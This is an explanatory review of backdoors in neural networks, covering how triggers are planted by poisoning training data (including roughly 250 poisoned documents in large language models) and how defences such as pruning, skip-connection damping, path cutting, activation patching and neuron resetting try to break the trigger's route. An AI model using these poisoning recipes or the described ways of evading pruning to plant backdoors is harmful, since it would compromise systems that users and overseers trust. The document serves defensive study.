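# Disrupting activation pathways to remove backdoors from neural networks

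## Backdoors and the internal route from trigger to output

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves as its user expects. The trigger can be a small patch in an image, a slight distortion of the whole image, a word or sentence in a text, or a writing style. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the network's response to it. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, the attacker usually makes the network assign triggered inputs to one chosen class, the target class.

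Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. One family of defences therefore works inside the network, where something must carry the signal from the trigger to the attacker's chosen output. These defences try to block that signal by resetting learned weights, correcting the layers that rescale signals, capping or randomly silencing internal units, or deleting components of a language model. A network that stops reacting to its trigger may still have the backdoor, since the behaviour may return after a little further training.

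### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker takes some training examples, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target class and puts them in the training set. Normal training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on all the examples. The trigger perfectly predicts the label in the poisoned examples, so the network learns to rely on it.

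*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was one of the first demonstrations of a backdoor in a neural network. Its trigger for small greyscale images of handwritten digits was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. Gu et al. tested all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. On clean images, the poisoned networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a clean network, which was 99.5% accurate. On images with the bright pixel, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Gu et al. then poisoned a road-sign detector with images of stop signs that carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classed 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean detector.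 When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Backdoors work in much the same way in text classifiers. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a network to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at random places in negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. With 100 poisoned reviews for a training set of 10,000, the sentence turned about 82% of negative test reviews positive, and a fifteen-word version turned 95%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 84%, within a fraction of a point of the clean model's. With only 50 poisoned reviews, the success rate fell to 58% for the short sentence and 78% for the long one.

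Surprisingly few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens (the word fragments that such models process). All the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Using 100 poisoned documents was not enough to plant the backdoor.

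Relabelled examples can expose the attack, since anyone who looks through the data may notice a hostile review marked as positive. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes attacks in which every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a human. An attacker with more access can instead edit the weights directly, or build the backdoor into the network's computational graph, where it does not depend on learned weights.

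### How researchers measure the attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Benign accuracy (BA), which some papers call clean accuracy, is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Write f for the network, T for the operation that adds the trigger, y for the true class of an input x, and t for the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* then gives

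ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ].

The condition after the bar excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Without it, a perfect network with no backdoor would show an ASR of 10% on a balanced test set of ten classes. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, make the same exclusion, as does *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025). Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, count the fraction of triggered test images that the network puts in the target class, without this exclusion. For an attack that aims to cause any wrong answer, they use one minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it. Small differences in ASR between papers therefore call for some caution.

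Even with the exclusion, a model with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero. Dai and Chen's clean model misclassified 15.5% of reviews. If its errors were spread evenly across both classes, it labelled about 15% of negative reviews as positive, so a defence that lowered the ASR to that level would have removed all of the backdoor's effect that the ASR can measure.

A low ASR also means little without the BA, because a broken network that gives the same non-target answer to every input has an ASR of zero. Yet in *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers and found that about 65% of the defences at AI conferences reported ASR, but only 48% reported BA. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

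Models that generate text have no fixed list of classes, so they need an adapted measure. For a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, Souly and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of triggered generations that change language. For the gibberish backdoor, they measure perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, and compare generations with and without the trigger.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, which Guo and colleagues write as poisoned / (poisoned + clean). Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates in the defence literature. The rate can be misleading when datasets differ greatly in size. Souly and colleagues found that an attack using 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on their smallest and largest models, although the documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training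 tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the percentage.

### The parts of a network that the defences alter

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple function to each sum. A neuron, or unit, is one such sum together with its function, and its output is its activation. In symbols, the activations of layer i are

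a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where training sets the weights W_i and the biases b_i. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which lets positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when it equals zero. ReLU has no upper limit, so a single neuron can in principle carry a very large signal. In image networks the neurons come in channels, each of which applies one small filter at every position in the picture, and papers on pruning often say "neuron" when they mean a whole channel.

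The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the trigger raises the target class's logit above all the others.

Many image networks also contain batch normalisation, a layer that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster and more stable. For each unit it computes

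y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets the scale γ and the shift β. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch of examples. At inference, it uses stored values estimated from the training data, so the operation becomes a fixed rescaling and shift. If the stored values come from a different mix of inputs than the layer now receives, its outputs are off-centre or wrongly scaled.

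Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time the network processed a training example, so that no unit could depend on particular other units being present. At test time they kept all the units and halved their outgoing weights. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes an implementation that instead scales up the remaining activations whenever dropout is on, doubling them at a rate of 0.5, to keep the expected size of the activations the same. This implementation also allows different dropout rates for training and evaluation. Dropout is usually off at inference, but a defender can switch it on.

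A skip connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) writes this as y = F(x) + x, where F is whatever the block computes. A signal already in x can therefore reach later layers even if a defender sets F to zero.

Most current language models are transformers, which extend the same principle of addition. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that vector. Some of these results come from attention heads, which compute a weight for each earlier token and add a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those tokens. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a trigger word early in a prompt can affect a later answer only through attention heads.

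Retraining all the weights of such a model takes a lot of compute, so many users train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, U and V, so that the layer uses W + UV. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. If the adapter's training data are poisoned, the backdoor is in UV, since nothing else in the model has changed.

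### Breaking the route

The idea of disrupting the route from trigger to output goes back to an observation by Gu and colleagues, who compared activations in their road-sign detector on clean and triggered images. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The other neurons in that layer did not respond to the trigger.

They used the discovery to strengthen the attack. In the detector for US signs, they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20, then retrained the later layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Accuracy on clean Swedish signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so at least in the retrained network, these neurons also affected the classification of clean signs. The defences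 start from the inference that turning these neurons down should weaken the attack.

The hypothesis is that the trigger's signal must pass through internal units to reach the output, and that a defender who breaks this activation pathway stops the attack and spares normal behaviour. The first part is almost certainly true of a backdoor that training has put into the weights. Whether the second part holds depends on how the network is organised internally.

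The defender has to disturb units that carry the trigger's signal. She can look for them, for instance, by their trigger-activated change (TAC), the difference in a unit's activation between the same inputs with and without the trigger, but this requires the trigger or a good guess at it. Or she can disturb so many units at random that she probably hits some of these. Disruption works better when few units carry the signal, because removing a handful out of hundreds leaves most of it intact. Normal behaviour must also depend little on the disturbed units, or lowering the ASR will also lower the BA.

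Liu and colleagues provided early evidence that these conditions can hold. They ran clean inputs through three backdoored networks, ranked the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and pruned (deleted) them one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. The ASR fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a road-sign detector. It fell sharply only after they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Many of the neurons pruned first were idle on clean and triggered inputs alike, so the networks had a lot of spare capacity and the backdoor did not necessarily occupy most of the layer.

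The same paper describes how an attacker who expects pruning can remove the third condition by training the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Deleting only dormant neurons then misses the backdoor, and deleting active neurons damages the normal task. The separation that Gu and colleagues observed resulted from how they trained their networks.

### What the defender holds

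The possible interventions depend on what the defender controls. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the cases by whether the user obtained a dataset, a training service or a finished model from someone else. A slightly different division is more useful for defences that act on the internal route.

A defender may control the training process, training the network herself on a downloaded dataset that may contain poisoned examples. She can reset neurons between training steps or choose the dropout rate, and she may be able to keep the backdoor from forming at all. But every pass over the data presents any poisoned examples again, so the network can relearn whatever she disrupts.

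Often the defender instead has a finished model and a small amount of clean data. Guo and colleagues describe a user who has outsourced the training and never sees the poisoned examples, but who may have clean data of his own. If he also has the weights, he can reset or prune parts of the model and then fine-tune it (train it further) on the clean data. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, and 33% act during it. Defence papers usually assume that the defender has some clean data. But Abad and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect people who download a public model to have clean data from its original training set, and they suggest testing with separate data of the same kind.

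The defender may instead be able to alter only inference. She leaves the weights as they are and caps activations, switches on dropout or subtracts something from the residual stream while the model runs. This needs no retraining, but the backdoor stays in the stored weights and still works for anyone who runs the model without these changes. The defender also needs access to the model's internal computation. A customer who reaches a model only through a provider's interface can preprocess the inputs, as Li and colleagues point out, but cannot modify the model.

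Li and colleagues also observe that a user with more control can still use a defence designed for one with little. For example, someone who trained a network herself can cap its activations when it runs. In all these cases, the defender normally does not know the trigger, so she can measure BA but not ASR. Liu and colleagues met this problem with pruning. The attack collapsed once a certain number of neurons had been deleted, but a defender in practice cannot see where that point lies. Research papers can report ASR because the experimenters planted the backdoor themselves.

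### A toy network

A small example makes the interventions easier to compare. A classifier receives an input whose correct class is not the target class. Four benign neurons feed the logit of the correct class, and each has activation 1 whether or not the trigger is present. Trigger neurons feed the logit of the target class and have activation 0 when the trigger is absent. All weights are 1, so each logit is the sum of the activations that feed it.

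In version A of the network, one trigger neuron carries the whole signal, with an activation of 10. In version B, five trigger neurons share the signal, each with an activation of 2.

| | Benign neurons | Trigger neurons when the trigger is present | Correct against target, with trigger | Correct against target, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 at activation 1 | 1 at activation 10 | 4 against 10 | 4 against 0 |
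| Version B | 4 at activation 1 | 5 at activation 2 | 4 against 10 | 4 against 0 |

With the trigger, the correct class scores 4 × 1 = 4 in both versions. The target class scores 1 × 10 = 10 in version A and 5 × 2 = 10 in version B, so the attack succeeds in both. Without the trigger, the correct class scores 4 and the target class scores 0, so both versions give the right answer.

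## How the trigger's route has been traced

The trigger neurons of the toy network are easy to find because only their activations change when the trigger is added to an input. A real network has thousands of units, and some may respond to the trigger without affecting the output. Suppose version A had another neuron that also jumps from 0 to 10 when the trigger is present but has an outgoing weight of zero. Its activation would perfectly indicate the trigger, but the target class would still score 10 against 4 if that neuron were deleted.

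A unit whose activation correlates with the trigger may be part of the route. To show that it is, a researcher has to alter the unit and observe a change in the output. These two tests often identify different units.

### Units that respond to the trigger

Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures the response of each unit. Write f_{l,i}(x) for the activation of neuron i in layer l on input x, and δ for the trigger. Then

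TAC_{l,i}(x) = f_{l,i}(x + δ) − f_{l,i}(x).

Researchers average this over many inputs. In the toy network, the average is 10 for version A's trigger neuron, 2 for each of version B's trigger neurons, and 0 for the benign neurons.

Measuring a neuron's trigger-activated change (TAC) requires an input that carries the trigger, so pruning methods rank neurons by substitutes, such as low activity on clean inputs or unusually large weights. These rankings often agree poorly with TAC, according to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to estimate TAC from clean data alone.

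Their estimate covers only the latent representation, the vector of activations just before the final linear layer. Whatever the trigger does in earlier layers has to show up in this vector if it is to affect the logits. Write x̂_i for the vector that clean example i produces, and w_k for the weights that lead from it to the logit of class k. For each class, the method looks for the smallest single shift s_k that would push every clean example into that class:

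minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x̂_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every example i.

The condition requires class k's logit to be at least as high as class j's after the shift (the formula leaves out the biases). For each j, only the most resistant example matters, so a problem with C classes has C − 1 constraints, and a standard convex solver can solve it.

The defender then has to identify the target class. Poisoned training tends to move that class's boundary closer to the clean examples, so its shift should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues tested this with six attacks on three image datasets, and the target class had the shortest shift every time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the mean length, while the next shortest was at most 0.55 below. But the cut-off for flagging a class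 has to suit the dataset. They used 2 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Even in a clean network, one TinyImageNet class was 2.45 below the mean. The method also assumes only one target class.

The shift for that class serves as the estimate of TAC. Iwahana and colleagues plotted this estimate against the true TAC and found a strong correlation. That is better support than the theoretical argument, which is that a trigger makes a small change to the input, so its effect on the latent representation should also be small, though large enough to change the class. This argument does not hold in general, because a network can amplify a small change in its input.

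Even so, deleting the neurons with the largest estimated change did not reliably stop the attacks. The average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 46% after pruning. Fine-tuning the network instead, so that it gave the correct class for both x̂_i and the shifted vector x̂_i + s_k, lowered the average to 2.4%. For a visible patch, pruning lowered the ASR from 100% to 38%, but ordinary fine-tuning on clean data then brought it back to 100%, so pruning had evidently left part of the backdoor in place.

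### Cutting a suspected route

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues traced and cut the trigger's route through a small network that labels computer traffic as benign or malicious. Each input is 121 numbers summarising one connection. The network has three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights.

Their method relies on the fact that, for any one input, ReLU either turns a hidden neuron off or passes on its weighted sum unchanged. An active path is a chain of weights that leads from an input feature to the output through neurons that are on. Along these paths the network only multiplies and adds, so for that input its output, before any final function, is a linear formula:

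h = β_1 x_1 + β_2 x_2 + … + constant.

Feature j contributes β_j x_j to the output. For example, a network with inputs x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1 might have two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x_1 − x_2) = 1 and ReLU(x_2 − x_1) = 0. Its output is three times the first neuron plus five times the second. Since the second neuron is off, the formula for this input is 3x_1 − 3x_2, and the features contribute 6 and −3. If the inputs were x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2, only the second neuron would be on, and the formula would be 5x_2 − 5x_1.

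The planted trigger was an unusual value of time-to-live, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. The highest value in a connection was always between 62 and 64 in the original data. Høyheim and colleagues set it to 66 in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones among them as benign. After training, they calculated each feature's contribution for the records that the network classed as benign, and clustered similar records. One cluster contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66. The other contained about 38,600, of which three had that value. This feature's contribution also differed more between the clusters than any other feature's.

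To trace the trigger's paths, the researchers recorded the complete set of weights connected to active neurons for each record. They counted how many records in each cluster shared the same set and kept only sets that occurred more than 50 times. Without this threshold, the two clusters might both have used every path. Among the weights from the suspicious feature to the first hidden layer, they then set to zero those on the trigger cluster's frequent paths and those that neither cluster used. The network needed no retraining.

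Before the cut, the network detected 5.19% of malicious connections that carried the trigger. Afterwards it detected 90.91%, the same rate as without the trigger. Detection without the trigger had fallen only slightly, from 91.34% in the original network. In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest time-to-live value to 61. Detection of triggered malicious traffic rose from 0% to 90.48%, and detection without the trigger stayed at 90.91%.

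These results are good, but the problem was favourable. The cut was at the input, on one or two features that normally indicate little about whether traffic is malicious, so the network could work without much of their signal. A patch in an image covers pixels that the network also needs for ordinary recognition, so the same cut might do more harm there. Høyheim and colleagues think the method could extend to convolutional image networks, but they did not try it.

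The method also needs data containing the trigger, which someone who downloaded a finished model usually lacks. It cannot distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or a strong but legitimate correlation, so an analyst has to judge what it finds. Høyheim and colleagues used a single synthetic dataset, and the suspicious features stood out less when the trigger involved two features. They call for stronger experimental evidence, including comparisons with other defences on the same data and tests on backdoors that someone else has planted.

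### Weakening the skip connections

A defender can also weaken a larger part of the network without first picking out any units. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, did this to the skip connections of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the signal on a skip connection by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

z_i = f(z_{i−1}) + γ z_{i−1}.

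With γ = 1 the network is unchanged, and with γ = 0 the skip connection is gone.

In one experiment, researchers scaled all the skip connections by a small factor γ during training, which shrinks the gradients that flow back through them. The attack success rate (ASR) and benign accuracy (BA) barely changed. In the other, they lowered γ at inference in trained backdoored networks, one layer at a time. At certain layers, this reduced ASR faster than BA. These layers were not necessarily the first or last, and they were similar for a visible patch and for WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the whole image.

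The training experiment shows that a network can learn a backdoor without strong skip connections, which agrees with the fact that attacks also work on networks that have none. In the inference experiment, the network has already learned its backdoor with the skip connections at full strength. The trigger's signal depends on some of them, and the later layers cannot adjust when a defender suddenly weakens one. A route can therefore be necessary in a trained network even though the network could have learned to use another.

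Yang and colleagues built a defence on the second result. The defender does not know the real trigger, so she retrains the suspicious model on data poisoned with a trigger of her own and finds the layer where damping lowers the ASR most. She then returns to the original model, removes the skip connection at this critical layer and fine-tunes the layer on clean data. In the experiments, the defender had 10% of the benign samples and fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes over the data). The table gives BA and ASR on CIFAR-10 for four attacks, with removal alone, fine-tuning alone and both together.

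| BA / ASR (%) | Visible patch | Blended trigger | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.0 / 97.0 | 90.9 / 83.1 | 92.2 / 100 | 91.5 / 96.8 |
| Skip connection removed | 14.3 / 0 | 21.6 / 0 | 18.7 / 0 | 12.8 / 0 |
| Critical layer fine-tuned | 91.8 / 96.7 | 91.7 / 55.9 | 92.1 / 99.3 | 91.1 / 93.5 |
| Both | 89.1 / 0.3 | 88.6 / 0.3 | 89.9 / 4.6 | 88.8 / 0.4 |

Removing the skip connection alone brought the ASR to zero, but it also lowered the BA to close to 10%, the accuracy of guessing. These networks no longer worked, so their ASR is little evidence of where the trigger's signal ran. On a dataset of German traffic signs, removing the connection lowered the ASR of the visible patch from 95.4% to 0.7%, while the BA only fell from 98.3% to 97.6%. The patch therefore relied on a connection that ordinary recognition barely needed. For WaNet on the same dataset, however,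 the BA fell to 22.4%.

Fine-tuning the layer alone left most of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 in place, probably because the network already classified clean images well, so training on them changed it little. Once the skip connection was gone, the layer had to adjust to its absence, and nothing in the clean data would rebuild the trigger's route. Yang and colleagues did not test whether further training or a changed trigger would restore the backdoor.

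### Following a trigger through a language model

In a language model, the trigger's signal also has to move between tokens. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, traced this movement in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A phrase of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

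The main technique was activation patching. The researcher runs the model once with the trigger and once with a fake or damaged version of it, then repeats the second run with one component's activation copied from the first. If the output moves towards French, that component carries some of the trigger's effect.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, using 1,000 English passages. All three models combined information about the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers, usually at the trigger's last token.

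Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, which can be written LD. For the damaged run, they replaced the input vectors of the trigger's nine tokens with random noise. The effect of a component is then

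recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_damaged) / (LD_trigger − LD_damaged).

A recovery of 0% means that the copied activation made no difference, and 100% means that it restored the trigger's whole effect.

**The early layers assemble the trigger.** In layers 3 to 7, attention heads collect information from the nine tokens and add it to the residual stream of the last one. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. This resembles version B of the toy network, where removing a single unit takes away only part of the signal. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the nine tokens, the individual heads' effect vanished. The order of the three whole words mattered much less. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the original order, at least 96% in four other orders and 69.8% in full reverse. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads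 first combine the tokens of each word and then add up the three results.

**The middle layers carry the signal.** Between layers 8 and 30, the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately) made no positive contribution to the effect. The signal remained in the residual stream, but in a form that did not look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to tell French from English at each layer. The probes recognised ordinary French text throughout, but classified triggered English text as English in most of the middle and late layers.

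They interpret this as a separate subspace, at right angles to the direction that distinguishes French from English. The evidence for that geometry is weak, because they estimated the direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and the pairs agreed with one another only in layers 0 to 5. The middle layers had no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The probes do show that a defender who looks for signs of French in these layers can miss the trigger.

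The last layer turns the trigger's signal into French output. Its feed-forward block accounted for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 accounted for another 22% on average, but this varied greatly between prompts, and switching it off did not reliably stop the trigger from working.

Kulumba and colleagues then reversed the test to see whether the route was necessary. In a run with the working trigger, they replaced the last token's vector at a single layer with the one from the damaged run. Whichever layer they chose, this eliminated the shift towards French. When the damage came from noise, the measured reduction exceeded 100%, partly because the noise often broke the model, producing degenerate text in six of the ten cases they checked. When they used common English words instead of noise at three of the layers, the reduction was around 95%.

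This outcome is almost guaranteed at the last layer, because the model computes the next token from that vector. It is more informative at earlier layers, because later attention heads could have read the trigger again from the preceding tokens and evidently did not do so to any great extent. The trigger therefore has a bottleneck, but the vector is a poor target for a defence because it also carries everything else the model needs to continue the text. Corrupting it could produce nonsense, and the experiment did not measure how much of the model's normal ability would be lost.

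Removing attention heads would be a narrower intervention. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads with the strongest effect for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for text naturally in the language it triggers. The lists shared between three and six heads, far more than expected by chance. For German, deleting the shared heads made the correct continuation much less probable both with the trigger and in ordinary German text, so the trigger and the model's normal German relied on the same heads. For French, deleting them made almost no difference in the two larger models, even though patching had ranked them among the most influential. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce it.

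The two studies do not fully agree. Lasnier and colleagues found most of the important heads of the 8-billion-parameter model in its upper third, where Kulumba and colleagues saw the signal pass through with little contribution from any component. The difference may come from the studies' different controls and output measures, but it is also a reason not to treat either map as complete.

### Features that detect and features that control

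If the whole vector is too much to remove and single heads are too little, a defender might look for a direction inside the vector. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, searched the two smaller Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d_j and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j.

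Each direction is a feature, and h_j is its strength on the current input. A feature that activates only when the trigger is present might be the part to delete.

Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if it is active on triggered prompts and inactive on two kinds of control, ordinary training text and plain requests for a translation. They include the translation requests to rule out features that merely represent French or German. They score detection with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They count a feature as a causal handle only if setting it to zero suppresses the language switch or adding its direction to a prompt without the trigger causes one.

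Many features detected the trigger accurately but had little or no effect on the output language when zeroed or added. This was typical of features in the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. Interventions worked best on features in the residual stream. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, zeroing a set of selected features lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points, and adding a single feature made up to 95% of untriggered prompts continue in French. The best detectors in these experiments had an F1 of 1. A different autoencoder design also produced detectors with an F1 of 1, but zeroing its features lowered the rate by at most 6 points, and adding one switched at most 2% of prompts to French. For German, the best F1 in one group of autoencoders was 0.946, but zeroing features lowered the rate of German continuations by only 2 points,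 and adding one switched only 7% of prompts.

The scores for detection and control within a group can come from different training runs, so they do not always describe the same feature. The gap between them is still large enough to matter for defences that delete a backdoor direction, because a direction that separates triggered from clean inputs may well have no influence on what the model writes. Distinguishing detection from control required intervening on prompts with a known trigger. Antoun and colleagues also used the trigger to select the features, and the 79-point reduction came from autoencoders trained on data in which they had raised the share of triggered examples from about 0.02% to 1%. A defender who does not know the trigger could not take any of these steps directly.

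## Resetting neurons while the model is trained

A defender who trains a network on possibly poisoned data can look for the pathway the trigger activates without knowing the trigger. Any poisoned examples are in her training data, so she can record how the neurons respond to them while the network learns. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang et al., 2022) uses this idea in a training method called NONE. It alternates between ordinary training and a clean-up step that gives suspicious neurons new random weights and discards suspicious examples.

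Earlier defences for this situation assumed that a model learns the backdoor and the normal task differently during training. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade these defences by poisoning slowly, and that they do not help against backdoors that arise from clean data. NONE is instead based on a claim about the shape of the region of input space that a backdoor occupies.

### A backdoor as a flat region of inputs

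Wang and colleagues describe a trigger by a mask m and a pattern t. The mask is 1 at each position that the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else. Adding the trigger to an input x gives

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The covered pixels take the pattern's values and the others keep their own.

Now let A be the matrix with the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let b = At. For any triggered input,

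A T(x) − b = A(I − A)x + AAt − At = 0,

because AA = A when every entry of the mask is 0 or 1. All triggered inputs therefore satisfy the equation Ax = b. Conversely, any input that satisfies it has the pattern in the right place, so it is a triggered input. For example, if each input consists of two numbers and the trigger sets the second to 0.6, the triggered inputs form a horizontal line at height 0.6.

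The theorem behind NONE concerns an ideal backdoor, one that is both complete and precise. A backdoor is complete if every triggered input goes to the target class. It is precise if no other mask and pattern can move an input from another class into the target class. According to the theorem, a backdoor has both properties if and only if its only region is the set of inputs x with Ax = b. Wang and colleagues call this region a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in a space of many dimensions.

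They illustrated the theorem with small networks that sorted points in a plane into five classes. The trigger set the second coordinate to 0.6. As the poisoning rate rose from 7.5% to 15%, the region the networks assigned to the target class came closer to the ideal line.

The theorem mostly restates the definitions in geometric terms, and it describes the inputs that a backdoor affects, not the weights or neurons responsible. Its conditions also contradict each other if read strictly. Enlarging the trigger by one pixel creates a different trigger, but every input that carries the larger patch also carries the original. A complete backdoor therefore sends those inputs to the target class, so it cannot be precise. Wang and colleagues accept that real backdoors only approximate the ideal, with an ASR below 100% and some similar triggers that also work.

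The word "hyperplane" is also imprecise. A trigger of one pixel in a greyscale image defines a hyperplane, but a 3 by 3 patch in a colour image fixes 27 values. The inputs with those values form a flat region with 26 fewer dimensions than a hyperplane.

The proof also requires a fixed pattern and a mask of zeros and ones, which is a more serious limitation. A blended trigger mixes a faint pattern into the image, which corresponds to a mask value such as 0.2. If the pattern is black (0), a pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.8 and a pixel of brightness 0.5 becomes 0.4. The triggered pixels then have different values, so the equation fails. WaNet, which warps the image, and photo-filter attacks have no fixed pattern, because the change to each pixel depends on the rest of the picture or on the pixel's own colour.

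### From inputs to neurons

NONE acts on neurons, so Wang and colleagues also have to explain how a backdoor affects them. They argue that it pushes neurons far above zero, where ReLU is linear, in layer after layer, so that the network responds almost linearly to the trigger. The support for this is empirical. In three types of image network, inputs with the trigger produced clearly higher activations than clean inputs.

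Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, later measured linearity for a wider range of attacks on CIFAR-10. They selected the neurons that responded most strongly to poisoned inputs, added random noise to the signals entering these neurons, and fitted a straight line relating the changes in each layer's input to the changes in its output. The linearity score measures how well the line fits, with 1 being a perfect fit.

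The patch attack from *BadNets* scored 0.99, compared with 0.47 for a clean network. WaNet scored 0.82, and a composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, scored 0.68. The response is therefore nearly linear for patches but less so for some other triggers. A blended trigger scored 1.00 even though the theorem does not cover it, so something other than the theorem must explain its near-linear response. Shiqing Ma is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

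### The training loop

Each round of NONE consists of four steps:

1. Train the network on the current data and record the activations of its neurons.
2. Flag the neurons that are almost always in ReLU's positive range, with a threshold of 0.95.
3. Discard examples that produce outlying activations.
4. Reinitialise the flagged neurons with random weights, and return to training on the remaining data.

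To find outlying examples, NONE splits a neuron's activations into a low group and a high group. It tries every possible dividing point and chooses the one that minimises

(σ_low² + σ_high²) / (μ_low − μ_high)²,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group. The best split has tight groups that are far apart. Take the activations 0.8, 1, 1.2, 9 and 11. A division between 1.2 and 9 gives a ratio of about 0.01, while a division between 9 and 11 gives about 0.19, so NONE chooses the first. It then uses the mean and spread of the low group to judge which examples are outliers.

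If the rule for flagging neurons counts activations over the whole training set, it would flag the toy network's four benign neurons and miss the trigger neurons. The benign neurons are above zero on every input, while the trigger neurons are above zero only on poisoned inputs, perhaps 5% of the data.

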